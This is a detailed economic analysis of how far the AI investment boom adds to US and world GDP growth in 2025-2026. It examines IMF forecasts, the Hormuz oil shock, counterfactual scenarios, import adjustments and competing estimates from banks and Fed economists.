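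The same shortcut does not work with PPP weights. Multiplying a gross American contribution by the American PPP weight treats servers made in Taiwan as if Americans had produced them at American prices. In the invented example, multiplying A's gross contribution of 1.0 point by its PPP weight gives 0.30 points instead of the correct 0.48. So if the 0.5 estimate is gross, the 0.07 in the table is a poor guide to how much American AI spending added to world growth on the headline measure.

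If the 0.5 is import-adjusted, both figures in the table cover only production inside the United States. The suppliers' gains are additional and could be of similar size. Taiwan, which produces about 1 percent of world output at PPP, grew by 8.8 percent in 2025. If it would have grown by 3 percent without the boom, the extra growth added almost 0.06 points to world growth. That is nearly as much as the 0.07 from the United States, whose economy is about 15 times as large.

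Neither reading gives a figure for 2026, the year of Georgieva's claim, because that depends on how much AI investment rises in 2026.

### What the 32 economies show

In the October forecast, 32 economies account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 economies in April. The remaining economies, well over a hundred, contribute less than 0.2 of the 3.1 percentage points of growth.

Economists make such a count by multiplying each country's growth rate by its weight, ranking the results and adding them from the top until they reach 95 percent of world growth. The largest economies come first almost regardless of what drives their growth. China, India and the United States together supply close to 60 percent of world growth at purchasing power parity, and the IMF attributes India's contribution mainly to domestic demand and services.

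The fall from 54 to 32 probably reflects in part the AI boom, with a few technology exporters pulling away from the rest, but shrinking economies can also lower the count. In a world of ten equally large countries that each grow by 3 percent, each adds 0.3 points to world growth, and it takes all ten to reach 95 percent of the total. If war causes one of them to shrink by 12 percent while the other nine grow as before, world growth falls to 1.5 percent. Five countries are then enough to account for all of it, so the count drops from ten to five without a technology boom.

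In April, the IMF expected the Middle East and Central Asia to grow by 1.9 percent in 2026. It cut that to 0.7 percent in July, and by October it expected a contraction of 0.3 percent, 정 reports. Saudi Arabia's economy is forecast to shrink by 3.3 percent, according to Xinhua, and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10 percent. Because shrinking economies reduce net world growth, fewer of the growing ones are needed to account for 95 percent of it.

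The effect would be weaker if the IMF took 95 percent of the growth in expanding economies alone. In the ten-country world, the count would then fall only from ten to nine. Neither Associated Press nor Xinhua explains the method.

The finding also compares two forecasts rather than two years. The IMF's economists expected more concentrated growth in October than they had in April, when they assumed a short war. Without a count for a calm year such as 2019, it's hard to tell whether 32 is unusually low or 54 unusually high.

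Some of the IMF's other evidence on unevenness counts every country equally. In October, the IMF cut its forecasts for roughly 47 percent of economies but raised its world forecast. This is possible because a small island state counts as much as China in the 47 percent but barely affects the world figure.

A comparison in the IMF's July update seems to use a similar average. In the first quarter of 2026, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) grew on average 4.4 points faster than forecast at an annualized rate, while the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short. World growth still beat its forecast by 0.3 points. If both averages were weighted by economic size, the four exporters would have to produce about 13 percent of world output, but they produce around 4 percent. The 0.3-point shortfall is therefore probably a simple average across countries.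 China, which also grew faster than expected, would barely change such an average but has a large effect on world growth.

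## How the IMF separated the AI boom from the war and other forces

To test Georgieva's claim that AI investment is keeping world growth near 3 percent, economists would need to compare the actual world with one that has the same war but no AI boom. They would normally run a model of the world economy with and without the boom and compare the growth rates.

Estimates of growth in 2026 without the AI boom could depend on how economists remove the boom. They could assume that AI investment stopped rising at the end of 2025. It would then add nothing to growth in 2026, but the data centers would still exist and share prices might still be high. Or they could assume that the boom never began. AI investment would again add nothing to growth in 2026, but companies would have spent more on other projects over the years, and households would own less valuable shares.

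No such pair of model runs for 2026 is known. The IMF's published evidence consists of forecast errors, an estimate of how energy markets adapted to the war, and model scenarios for the years ahead.

### Forecast surprises

The four big exporters of AI hardware beat the IMF's first-quarter growth forecasts by 4.4 percentage points on average, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea's economy grew at an annualized rate of 7.5 percent, against a forecast of 1.8 percent, according to Axios. If the 4.4 is a simple average, the other three countries beat their forecasts by about 4 points on average, so Korea alone did not produce the result.

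Comparing two groups of countries rules out some rival explanations. If borrowing had become cheaper everywhere, both groups would have done better than forecast, and the 4.7-point gap between them would not have changed. But the comparison can't rule out anything that helped the four exporters in particular.

Part of the gap could be ordinary quarterly noise, which annualized rates magnify. Korea's 7.5 percent means its economy grew by about 1.8 percent in three months, when the IMF had expected about 0.4 percent. A few large shipments that left in January instead of December could explain some of the difference. The four countries also sell chips for phones and cars, so a recovery in those markets would look like an AI effect.

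The IMF may also have been too pessimistic about energy importers. Korea buys much of its energy from the Middle East, and the war began between the January and April forecasts, so it affected only part of the first quarter. If the IMF expected expensive oil to hurt Korea sooner than it did, chips don't explain all of the surprise. But other energy importers should then have beaten their forecasts too, and the rest of the world on average did not.

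AI hardware is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap. Petya Koeva Brooks, an IMF economist, told reporters in July that the strength of the technology cycle and AI investment had surprised the IMF since April. The IMF also raised its 2026 forecast for Vietnam by 0.4 points to 7.5 percent because technology exports were stronger than expected. Later trade data also fit this explanation. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article on ifeng that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Korean exports in September were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier. Higher chip prices account for some of that increase.

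Like a forecast revision, a surprise leaves out whatever forecasters already expected. If forecasters expect chip exports to add 2 percentage points to Korea's growth and they add 5, the surprise is only 3 points.

The surprise also adds little to world growth. If a country grows 4.4 points faster than forecast at an annualized rate for one quarter, its GDP ends up about 1.1 percent higher than forecast. If GDP stays that much higher for the rest of the year, annual growth is 1.1 points higher. The four exporters produce about 4 percent of world output, so this would add between 0.04 and 0.05 points to world growth in 2026. If AI is adding several tenths of a point to world growth, most of that must have been in the forecasts already or must come from other countries.

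The gap between the groups may overstate AI's boost to growth. If AI companies' borrowing pushes up interest rates in countries that sell no hardware, those countries grow more slowly and the gap widens. The boost from AI would then look stronger, although the boom had made part of the world worse off.

### The October revisions

Forecast revisions are like surprises, but they cover a whole year and include what forecasters expect to happen next. The table shows how the IMF's forecasts for 2026 changed. Its figures come from 后, Xinhua and the Korean report on the October forecasts.

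| Economy | Growth forecast for 2026 (percent) | Change (points) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.3 | +0.7 | July |
| Britain | 1.3 | +0.5 | April |
| United States | 2.3 | 0 | April |
| Euro area | 1.1 | 0 | April |
| Saudi Arabia | −3.3 | −5.0 | July |

Korea's upgrade and Saudi Arabia's cut match the IMF's description of a world divided by chips and war. The Saudi revision was seven times as large, so it takes several times more off world growth than the Korean upgrade adds, even though Saudi Arabia's economy is somewhat smaller than Korea's.

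Britain is harder to fit into this pattern. The IMF does not name it among the suppliers of AI hardware, yet the forecast for Britain rose by half a point. Forecasts can improve because a shock does less damage than forecasters feared, which could also explain part of Korea's upgrade.

The IMF's 2026 growth forecast for the United States has not changed since April, although the country accounts for more than half of the world's AI investment. AI could still be adding to American growth, because the April forecast already included a great deal of AI spending, and any good news about AI since then may have offset bad news about energy. The IMF explains the forecast by citing technology investment, consumer spending, budget policy, easy financial conditions and strong productivity, but gives no number for any of them.

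### What the Hormuz estimate measures

Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil went through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. The IMF estimated that closing it would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if supply had not responded. According to Xinhua, rerouted Gulf oil, extra production elsewhere, oil from stocks and the world economy's lower need for oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 points.

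The figures fit those Tenreyro gave at her press conference. Adding 0.3 points back to the 3.1 percent forecast gives growth of 3.4 percent with the strait open. Subtracting the full 0.9 points from that gives 2.5 percent, her figure for growth without the adjustments in energy markets.

The AI boom is present in all three cases, so comparing them can't show how much it adds to growth. The differences between the cases could be the same whether the boom added 0.1 percentage points or a full point.

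| World growth in 2026 (percent) | AI adds 0.1 points | AI adds 1.0 point |
|---|---|---|
| Strait open | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Strait closed, energy markets adapt | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Strait closed, no adaptation | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Strait closed, energy markets adapt, no AI boom | 3.0 | 2.1 |

The IMF's energy figures are the same in both worlds. Only the last row differs, and that is the row that matters for Georgieva's claim. In the first world, growth would have been around 3 percent even without AI, so AI is not keeping it at that level. In the second, it would be closer to 2 percent without AI.

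The table assumes that the effects of AI and energy can be added together, which is not quite true. Data centers need a lot of electricity, so the boom makes an energy shortage worse. A shortage can also slow the boom, and the October WEO warns that limits on energy could weaken the momentum from AI.

The gap between the IMF's April "adverse scenario" and its October forecast doesn't measure AI's contribution to growth. In the April scenario, a longer conflict cut world growth to 2.5 percent. The conflict did drag on, but the IMF now expects growth of 3.1 percent. It attributes a gap of the same size, 0.6 points, to adjustments in energy markets, which implies growth of 2.5 percent without them. Crediting AI with the 0.6 points would therefore count them twice. The two 2.5 percent figures also describe different things, because the April scenario made its own assumptions about energy supplies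 and AI.

Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, reports that without the war, the IMF's April forecast for 2026 growth would have been 3.4 percent, 0.1 points higher than in January, and that the IMF attributed the increase to technology. The October forecast plus the estimated loss from Hormuz also comes to 3.4 percent. If the AI boom had turned out much stronger than the IMF assumed in April, that total should have been higher, unless something else got worse.

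This arithmetic is rough, because the war did damage beyond closing the strait and the IMF rounds its figures. Still, both the arithmetic and the small size of the exporters' surprise suggest that unexpected AI strength since April has added little to world growth. AI's total contribution could be much larger, because the 3.4 percent already included the boom the IMF expected.

The October forecast assumes that oil will cost about 17 percent more than the $82 a barrel assumed in April. The adjustments in energy markets could explain much of the world economy's resilience to that increase, even without AI.

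Some of these forces, however, particularly the use of oil stocks and gains in energy efficiency, were close to their limits, Tenreyro said, according to ThaiPublica. If stocks run out in 2027, growth could fall even if AI investment continues as the IMF expects, and the fall would not be evidence of how much AI contributed in 2026.

### Tariffs, government spending and calm markets

The October WEO names the energy adjustments and the AI boom as the two main reasons for the world economy's resilience, in a passage quoted by the economist Michael Roberts in *Resilient?* (Roberts, 2026). It says that without the energy adjustments, the oil disruption alone would have "significantly reduced global growth in 2026". It also says the AI boom "boosted global activity and supported international trade", but the passage does not quantify either effect.

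Other institutions list more forces. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far* also credits quick support from governments and better economic policies in many developing countries. The OECD's *General assessment of the macroeconomic situation* notes that American tariffs were lower than the government first announced. Lower tariffs make trade in many goods cheaper, including servers and chips, so part of the growth in AI trade may be due to tariff policy.

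The IMF's October World Economic Outlook reportedly also describes higher defense spending and government measures that softened the rise in energy bills for households and companies. To isolate AI's effect, an economist would have to hold all of these forces constant.

Financial markets are the hardest to hold constant because the boom itself affected them. The WEO observes that the technology boom helped keep investors relaxed about wars and trade disputes. Without the boom, companies and governments might have found it harder to borrow during the energy shock. An economist who removes AI investment from a model but leaves markets just as calm will therefore underestimate how much the boom added to growth.

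### The IMF's AI scenarios

Scenarios are the closest the IMF comes to running a model with and without AI. Each one changes some assumptions and compares the result with the baseline. The IMF has published several AI scenarios in 2026, with results in different units.

| Scenario | Published | Effect compared with the baseline | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity quickly | January | +0.3 points | World growth in 2026 |
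| AI raises productivity over the medium term | January | +0.1 to +0.8 points a year | World growth |
| AI investment and technology shares fall | January | −0.4 points | World growth in 2026 |
| AI investment earns high returns | October | +0.6 percent | Level of world GDP in 2029 |
| AI disappoints and markets crash | October | up to −1.3 points | World growth in 2028 |

The January figures come from the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026). The IMF's baseline then was growth of 3.3 percent, so the optimistic case implied 3.6 percent, and a fall in AI investment and technology shares implied 2.9 percent. These forecasts predate the war, which lowered expected growth somewhat.

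The October results come from two accounts of the World Economic Outlook (WEO). The United States and Asia gain the most in the high-return case, which assumes a bigger build-out and earlier productivity gains. China's GDP ends up 0.7 percent above the baseline, mainly because China invests more at home and is central to Asia's supply chains, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报).

Ifeng describes three October cases. The optimistic one, with strong growth and low inflation, appears to be the high-return case. In another, AI is as productive as its supporters promise, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth weakens for a while, although the productivity gains eventually arrive.

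In the third case, AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than investors hoped. Investors lose confidence, investment falls in the United States, and Asia sells less hardware. Share prices crash and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower than in the baseline, and both rich and poor countries suffer. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast and did not say which case was most likely.

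Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, explains how such losses could spread. The biggest cloud companies invest in AI labs, which then buy computing from those same companies. If a lab's revenue disappoints, its investors lose part of their investment and one of their best customers. Many of the companies have also borrowed heavily, and people around the world own their shares.

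### Levels and growth rates

In October's high-return case, GDP is 0.6 percent higher after several years, whereas January's 0.3 points is a difference in growth in a single year, so the October effect is not necessarily twice as large. The October effect on growth in any one year depends on when the gains arrive, as three invented paths to the same 0.6 percent show.

| Path | Extra GDP in 2027, 2028 and 2029 (percent) | Extra growth in 2027, 2028 and 2029 (points) |
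|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Late gains | 0, 0, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0.6 |
| Early boom, then a dip | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 |

On the last path, the world is richer than in the baseline throughout but grows more slowly in 2029. If the gains are steady, the high-return case adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, slightly less than January's optimistic case added in 2026.

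Confusing annual growth with the level of GDP makes long-term gains look much smaller or larger than they are. Georgieva writes that AI could raise world growth by around half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would leave world GDP about 5 percent higher than otherwise after ten years. Comparing the half point directly with October's 0.6 percent would make the two gains look nearly the same size.

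If a crash instead lowers growth by 1.3 points in 2028 and growth then returns to its baseline rate, GDP stays about 1.3 percent below its baseline level in every later year. GDP would return to that level only if the world grew faster than the baseline rate for a time.

### A crash is not a world without the boom

In the October crash scenario, losing the AI boom takes 1.3 points off growth. This doesn't mean that the boom adds 1.3 points, because a world that loses a boom differs from one that never had it.

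In the invented world used earlier, GDP was 1,031 and AI investment had risen from 10 to 14. In the next year's baseline, AI investment rises more slowly, to 16. In a crash, it falls back to 10. Without the boom, it would have stayed at 10 throughout.

| | AI investment this year | AI investment next year | Contribution to next year's growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14 | 16 | +0.2 |
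| Crash | 14 | 10 | −0.4 |
| No boom | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Growth is 0.6 percentage points below the baseline in the crash scenario, but only 0.2 points below in the scenario without a boom. Using the crash as the counterfactual would make the boom's contribution look three times as large as it is.

The real difference could be even greater. A crash also bankrupts companies, frightens lenders and reduces households' savings, none of which would happen if there had never been a boom. But a mild correction can understate the boom's contribution because it removes only some of the investment. January's loss of 0.4 points could therefore overstate or understate what AI was contributing.

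For the same reason, the larger loss in the October case is not evidence that AI's contribution had tripled since January. That case may assume a worse crash. It also concerns 2028, by which time companies will have spent two more years building data centers and taking on debt.

The high-return case is no better as a counterfactual, because the baseline on the other side of the comparison already includes the boom.

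### What the baseline assumes about AI

Every scenario is a comparison with the baseline, so its results depend on how much AI the baseline already contains. The October baseline assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate, but neither Kurtenbach nor the other reporters say by how much. Moderation could mean that AI investment rises more slowly or stops rising. Martin Wolf of the Financial Times, whom Roberts quotes, thinks investment will probably stop growing at some point even if AI succeeds.

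The IMF expects world growth to rise to 3.4 percent in 2027. Much of the improvement probably comes from energy, because the IMF assumes in its baseline that the Strait of Hormuz will reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will be nearly back to normal by October. Some Gulf economies shrink by more than a tenth in 2026 and then grow quickly from a low base. Strong growth in 2027 would therefore not show that AI was still supporting the world economy.

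The IMF's view of AI's effect on productivity seems to have changed little between July and October. In July, according to Axios, the IMF's view was that AI was raising demand but its productivity gains were still to come. In October, the IMF again described AI as a demand shock and said it was not yet clear whether AI would also let economies produce more, 后 reports. Studies find that AI makes people much more efficient at particular tasks, but 中国证券报 notes that the WEO finds only a limited effect in economy-wide data.

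The October baseline, however, probably includes some productivity gains from AI, because the gains in the high-return case are larger and come sooner than in the baseline. The forecast for the United States also relies partly on strong productivity, though the reports do not link this to AI.

If most of AI's productivity gains come later, nearly all of its effect on growth in 2026 comes from what companies spend on building it. An economist estimating the counterfactual for 2026 could therefore leave productivity out with little loss of accuracy, but doing so for 2029 would be a serious mistake.

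### Effects that an accounting share leaves out

An accounting share covers only the rise in AI investment. The boom also changes how much households and other companies spend, and national accountants record those changes under other components of GDP.

**Stock-market wealth** raises household spending. Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* reports that the IMF said in January the AI boom had supported the value of people's assets. If enthusiasm for AI added $5 trillion to the value of the world's shares, and shareholders spent an extra 3 cents a year for each dollar gained, their spending would rise by $150 billion a year, or a little over 0.1 percent of world GDP. The accounts would record this as consumption, without linking it to AI.

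Like AI investment, this extra spending adds to growth only while it is rising, and growth drops if shares fall back.

**Interest rates** work in the other direction. In July, the IMF warned that demand from the technology boom could force central banks to keep rates higher to prevent their economies from overheating. Borrowing by AI companies may also raise the cost of credit more directly. Georgieva writes that the biggest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, the debt of borrowers with good credit ratings, rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. Lenders who buy those bonds have less to lend to a carmaker or a hospital, which may then have to pay a higher rate or build less.

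The IMF attributes the rise in world inflation in 2026, from 4.1 to 4.7 percent, mainly to energy and food rather than AI. It finds that rapidly rising memory-chip costs have pushed up goods prices in some advanced economies, but it attributes the rise in US core inflation, which excludes energy and food, mainly to travel services. Attributing all of this year's higher interest rates to AI would therefore exaggerate how much AI has hurt the rest of the economy.

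**Displaced investment** can be larger than either of these effects. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist quoted by ifeng, estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year. The construction industry can't do that much extra work without giving up other projects, unless it finds many more workers and machines. If AI investment rises by 4 and other investment falls by 1 as a result, AI's accounting contribution is still 4, but total investment rises by only 3.

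The AI boom displaces less non-AI investment when workers and machines are idle. The WEO, as quoted by Roberts, describes labor markets as "unexpectedly strong", which suggests that displacement is more than a minor correction.

In the IMF's bottleneck scenario, AI succeeds and companies want to build even more of it, but scarce chips and rising interest rates lower world growth for a while. AI investment would still count as a positive contribution in growth accounting during those years, as long as its volume kept rising.

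## How banks and other analysts estimate AI's share of growth

Estimates of AI's share of American growth range from zero to 92 percent, although most are based on the same official statistics. They cover different kinds of spending and different months, and only some subtract imports. Some are given in percentage points and others as a share of growth, which makes them look even further apart. Almost all of this work is about the United States, whereas Georgieva was talking about the world.

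### Estimates for 2026

The highest estimate for 2026 comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In *The Daily Spark*, Slok (2026) calculated that AI investment added roughly 1.3 percentage points to growth over the first three quarters. The economy grew by roughly 2 percent in those nine months, so AI's share was about 65 percent. Slok did not annualize these figures. At the same pace, AI investment would add about 1.7 points in a full year.

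He did not subtract imports either, and wrote that the net boost was probably "somewhat smaller". In the third quarter it was much smaller because AI imports almost offset AI investment, according to Econbrowser. In an estimate published in Kommersant, analysts at the company Euler found that imports took 1.5 percentage points off growth that quarter. By their count, semiconductors, computers, parts and telecommunications equipment made up 28 percent of US imports. If AI investment was about as large as AI imports, it added around 1.5 points before imports were subtracted.

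Bank economists sometimes describe AI's contribution to growth without giving a number. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas, who said the AI build-out was supporting the economy but was "not the only thing driving economic growth", a view that both Slok and Chinn could accept.

Goldman Sachs has the lowest estimate for the year as a whole. Its *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) puts AI's net contribution to measured growth at about 0.1 percentage points. Goldman's economists think official statistics miss part of what American chip companies produce, and including that part raises their 2026 estimate to 0.3 points.

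Goldman expects both numbers to rise in 2027, to 0.2 points as measured and 0.6 points with semiconductors, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The bank also expects American spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to climb from a little over $900 billion a year at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year at the end of 2027. That increase is worth roughly 1.4 percent of GDP, more than twice the 0.6-point contribution to growth. Imports account for much of the difference, and higher prices may account for some.

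The forecast for 2027 is compatible with another from the same bank. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Annual growth compares whole-year averages, so if spending climbs steeply in late 2026, it starts 2027 well above the 2026 average and adds to growth in 2027 even if it then rises more slowly.

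### One bank's estimate, calculated three ways

*How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) shows how much the method matters by applying three definitions to US growth between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Knightley is an economist at the Dutch bank ING.

| What Knightley counted | Share of US growth (percent) |
|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data center construction | 50.2 |
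| Computers and software only | 44 |
| Computers, software and data centers, minus net imports of computers and chips | 36 |

He prefers the last measure and rounds it down to a third because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. The broadest measure includes medical instruments and photocopiers, but dropping them changes the result by only about 6 percentage points because spending on those categories, though large, was not growing much.

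Subtracting imports removes less than a fifth of AI's contribution in Knightley's estimate but nearly all of it in Chinn's. One reason is that Chinn looked at a single quarter in which imports surged. Another is that Knightley converted the dollar value of imports into volumes with a price index for electronic components. Chip prices had soared, so this method counts much of the rise in their value as inflation. If finished servers rose less in price than the chips inside them, the method understates the volume of imports.

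Official import volumes support that suspicion. Imports of computers and parts started at roughly 1.1 percent of GDP and rose by about 45 percent over the same four quarters, which would take about 0.5 points off growth. Rising exports of the same goods would add back perhaps 0.15 points, leaving a net subtraction of about 0.35 points. If the economy grew by around 2 percent, Knightley subtracted only about 0.15 points. Using the larger figure would lower AI's share of growth from about a third to about a quarter.

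### The Federal Reserve economists' estimate

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve include software, data centers, power facilities and computers in AI investment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two quarters. In the first quarter of 2026, AI investment added 0.73 percentage points to annualized growth after a deduction of 0.45 points for net imports. In the last quarter of 2025, it added 0.75 points before the deduction for net imports and 0.14 points after it.

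The deduction covers only part of the imports. Trade figures don't separate business computers from those that households buy, so Soto and colleagues use a broader ratio as a guide:

$$w = \frac{\text{imports of capital goods}}{\text{imports of capital goods} + \text{imports of consumer goods}}$$

Both categories exclude cars, and the consumer goods category also excludes food. If $w$ is 60 percent, an extra $100 of imported computers counts as $60. The economists scale down exports in the same way, using export figures.

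This method is likely to subtract too little, because server imports probably grew faster than laptop imports and drove most of the growth in the total. In the first quarter of 2026, the volume of imported computers and parts rose by 21 percent. Subtracting the full increase would take about 1.2 points off growth, roughly as much as AI investment added before any deduction. Exports would offset some of this. The net contribution of AI investment for that quarter could therefore be anywhere between about zero and 0.73 points, depending on how many of the computers went to businesses.

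### Estimates for 2025

In early 2026, several Wall Street economists changed their minds about how much AI had contributed to growth in 2025. Gizmodo quotes Hatzius as saying that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth that year. His colleague Joseph Briggs said that the idea of AI-led growth was "a very intuitive story", which may have kept people from looking more closely at the data.

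The best-known estimate of the opposite kind is from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist. He found that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth, according to an October report in Fortune (2025). Furman doubted that the economy would have stopped growing without this spending.

Two estimates of AI's contribution to growth in the first three quarters of 2025 differ by a factor of three. The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) used data up to the third quarter and put AI's share of growth at 39 percent. That figure fits the three quarters together much better than the third quarter alone, to which Gizmodo attributes it, because information processing equipment contributed only 0.17 points in the third quarter. Growth averaged 2.5 percent over the three quarters, which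 would make AI's contribution about 1 percentage point. The consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics put the contribution of AI-related sectors over the same period at 0.3 points, according to Fortune (2026).

Pantheon's figure is lower than the gross contribution of information processing equipment alone, which averaged about 0.4 points in those quarters, so its economists must have subtracted imports or counted a narrow range of spending. The IMF's January estimate for technology investment in the same three quarters was also around 0.3 points.

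Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes Goldman's estimate of zero. Using the official figures, the investment research firm estimates that AI investment contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025. It says the contribution would have been 0.6 points if the BEA had not undermeasured investment in IT equipment.

Economists at JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were also lowering their estimates for 2025, according to a briefing for technology executives by Peerlabs (2026). The briefing puts AI's import-adjusted contribution between 0 and 0.5 percentage points, out of 2.2 percent growth. That range covers several institutions, so it can't be used as either bank's own estimate. No comparable estimate from Bank of America or Deutsche Bank is known.

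The table lists these estimates alongside the IMF's figure for the United States, most recent first. All of them leave out indirect effects, such as extra spending by people whose shares have gained value.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Imports subtracted? | AI's contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | Computers and software | Yes | About zero |
| Slok | Q1–Q3 2026 | AI investment, mostly software and computers | No | 1.3 points in nine months, or 65 percent |
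| Knightley | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software and data centers | Yes, after deducting exports | 36 percent |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Computers, software, data centers and power | Partly | 0.73 points, or 35 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | AI investment | Yes | 0.1 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | Computers, software, data centers and power | Partly | 0.14 points |
| Goldman Sachs, quoted by Gizmodo | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | "Basically zero" |
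| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment, including buildings and AI services | Apparently | 0.4 points |
| IMF annual report | 2025 | AI-related investment | Not stated | About 0.5 points |
| St. Louis Fed | Q1–Q3 2025 | Hardware, software, R&D and data centers | No | 39 percent, or about 1 point |
| Pantheon, quoted by Fortune | Q1–Q3 2025 | AI-related sectors | Not stated | 0.3 points, or 12 percent |
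| Furman, quoted by Fortune | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment and software | No | 92 percent |

The IMF's estimate of 0.5 percentage points is within the range of the other estimates for 2025. It is higher than the two that cover the whole year and try to subtract imports, which fits the earlier suspicion that the IMF did not subtract them.

### From 92 percent to zero

Furman's 92 percent and Hatzius's zero are both figures for the American economy in 2025. An economist can use official data to get from one to the other.

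**Categories** explain little of the gap. Furman counted all information processing equipment, including the photocopiers that Knightley leaves out. But the equipment unrelated to AI was hardly growing, and in the second and third quarters it pulled the total down, so a narrower definition would have given a similar or higher result.

Imports explain most of Goldman's estimate of "basically zero." The quarterly contributions of information processing equipment averaged just under 0.5 percentage points in 2025, and software contributed 0.26 points over the year, for a total of about 0.75 points before imports. At the end of 2024, the United States was importing computers and parts at a rate of about $220 billion a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of GDP. The volume rose by 90 percent over the next four quarters, which subtracted about 0.7 points and left less than 0.1 points. Goldman's economists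 presumably did the calculation differently, but "basically zero" is a fair description of this result.

The 92 percent figure is high mostly because it covers only the first half of 2025. For the full year, Furman's two categories contributed 0.63 points before subtracting imports, or 30 percent of total growth. The share was much higher in the first half because equipment spending jumped in the first quarter and the overall economy grew more slowly. His share would also be too high, by perhaps a third, if he subtracted inflation-adjusted spending directly from inflation-adjusted GDP, a shortcut that the BEA warns against.

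| Calculation for 2025 | Contribution (points) | Share of growth (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software, first half of the year | | 92 |
| Equipment and software, whole year | 0.63 | 30 |
| Equipment and software, minus imported computers and parts, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | less than 0.1 | less than 5 |

### Why shares become so large when growth is slow

A share of growth has AI's contribution on top and total growth underneath:

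$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AI's contribution}}{\text{AI's contribution} + \text{everything else's contribution}}$$

The share therefore depends on the rest of the economy as much as on AI. Suppose AI investment adds 0.5 percentage points every year.

| Contribution of everything else (points) | Total growth (percent) | AI's share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
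| −0.3 | 0.2 | 250 |
| −0.6 | −0.1 | −500 |

AI is doing the same amount in every row. In the last row, the economy shrinks slightly and the share has no sensible meaning.

The last quarter of 2025 came close to this. Pantheon noted that spending on computers and communications equipment rose by 61 percent, while investment in other equipment fell by 17 percent. The Fed economists put the gross contribution at 0.75 points and the import-adjusted contribution at 0.14 points. Before the 2026 annual update, growth was estimated at 0.5 percent, so these contributions were 150 and 28 percent of growth. At the later estimate of 0.2 percent, they would be 375 and 70 percent.

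Percentage points don't have this problem, so they are the better unit for comparing quarters or countries. The problem is less likely to arise with world growth, which rarely comes near zero. When world growth is 3.1 percent, each 0.1 percentage point that AI contributes is about 3 percent of the total.

### The dispute over imports

Analysts who subtract imports argue that GDP measures only domestic production, which is correct as accounting. IMF writers have not always subtracted them. To support the claim that American GDP would have been "markedly weaker" without AI, the IMF's March article cited a 16.5 percent rise over a year in investment in information processing equipment and software, which includes spending on imported equipment.

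One of the two main arguments against subtracting imports is that some of them would have come anyway, since offices and households needed computers before AI. But the calculation uses the rise in imports, not their level. If ordinary demand for foreign computers had grown by 5 percent in 2025, that growth would explain only about a twentieth of the 90 percent increase. The argument is stronger for single quarters in which importers hurried to avoid a tariff.

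An economist who excludes imported office computers from the import figure must also exclude them from AI investment. Otherwise the estimate counts them as investment without subtracting them as imports, and AI's contribution to growth comes out too high.

The usual subtraction also misses some AI imports. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed whom Axios cites, found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Only about half of these products were computer hardware. The rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Some of this other equipment would have been imported without AI, but an estimate that subtracts only computer imports counts all of it as American production.

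"They would have come anyway" can also mean that companies would have spent the money on other imports if there had been no AI boom. If a company buys $100 of foreign servers instead of $100 of foreign machinery, American GDP stays the same. If the company would otherwise have bought American machinery, GDP is $100 lower than it would have been. This version of the argument therefore supports an estimate of zero or less.

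Chinn looks at knock-on effects instead. He writes that American companies make few substitutes for the imported hardware, so buying it abroad may displace little domestic production. Most AI equipment also creates little extra activity in the United States. He makes an exception for the construction of data centers and power stations, which his figures don't separate from the rest of the economy. Local builders spend some of their earnings from this work nearby, so the boom can raise output a little even in a quarter when imports offset the investment.

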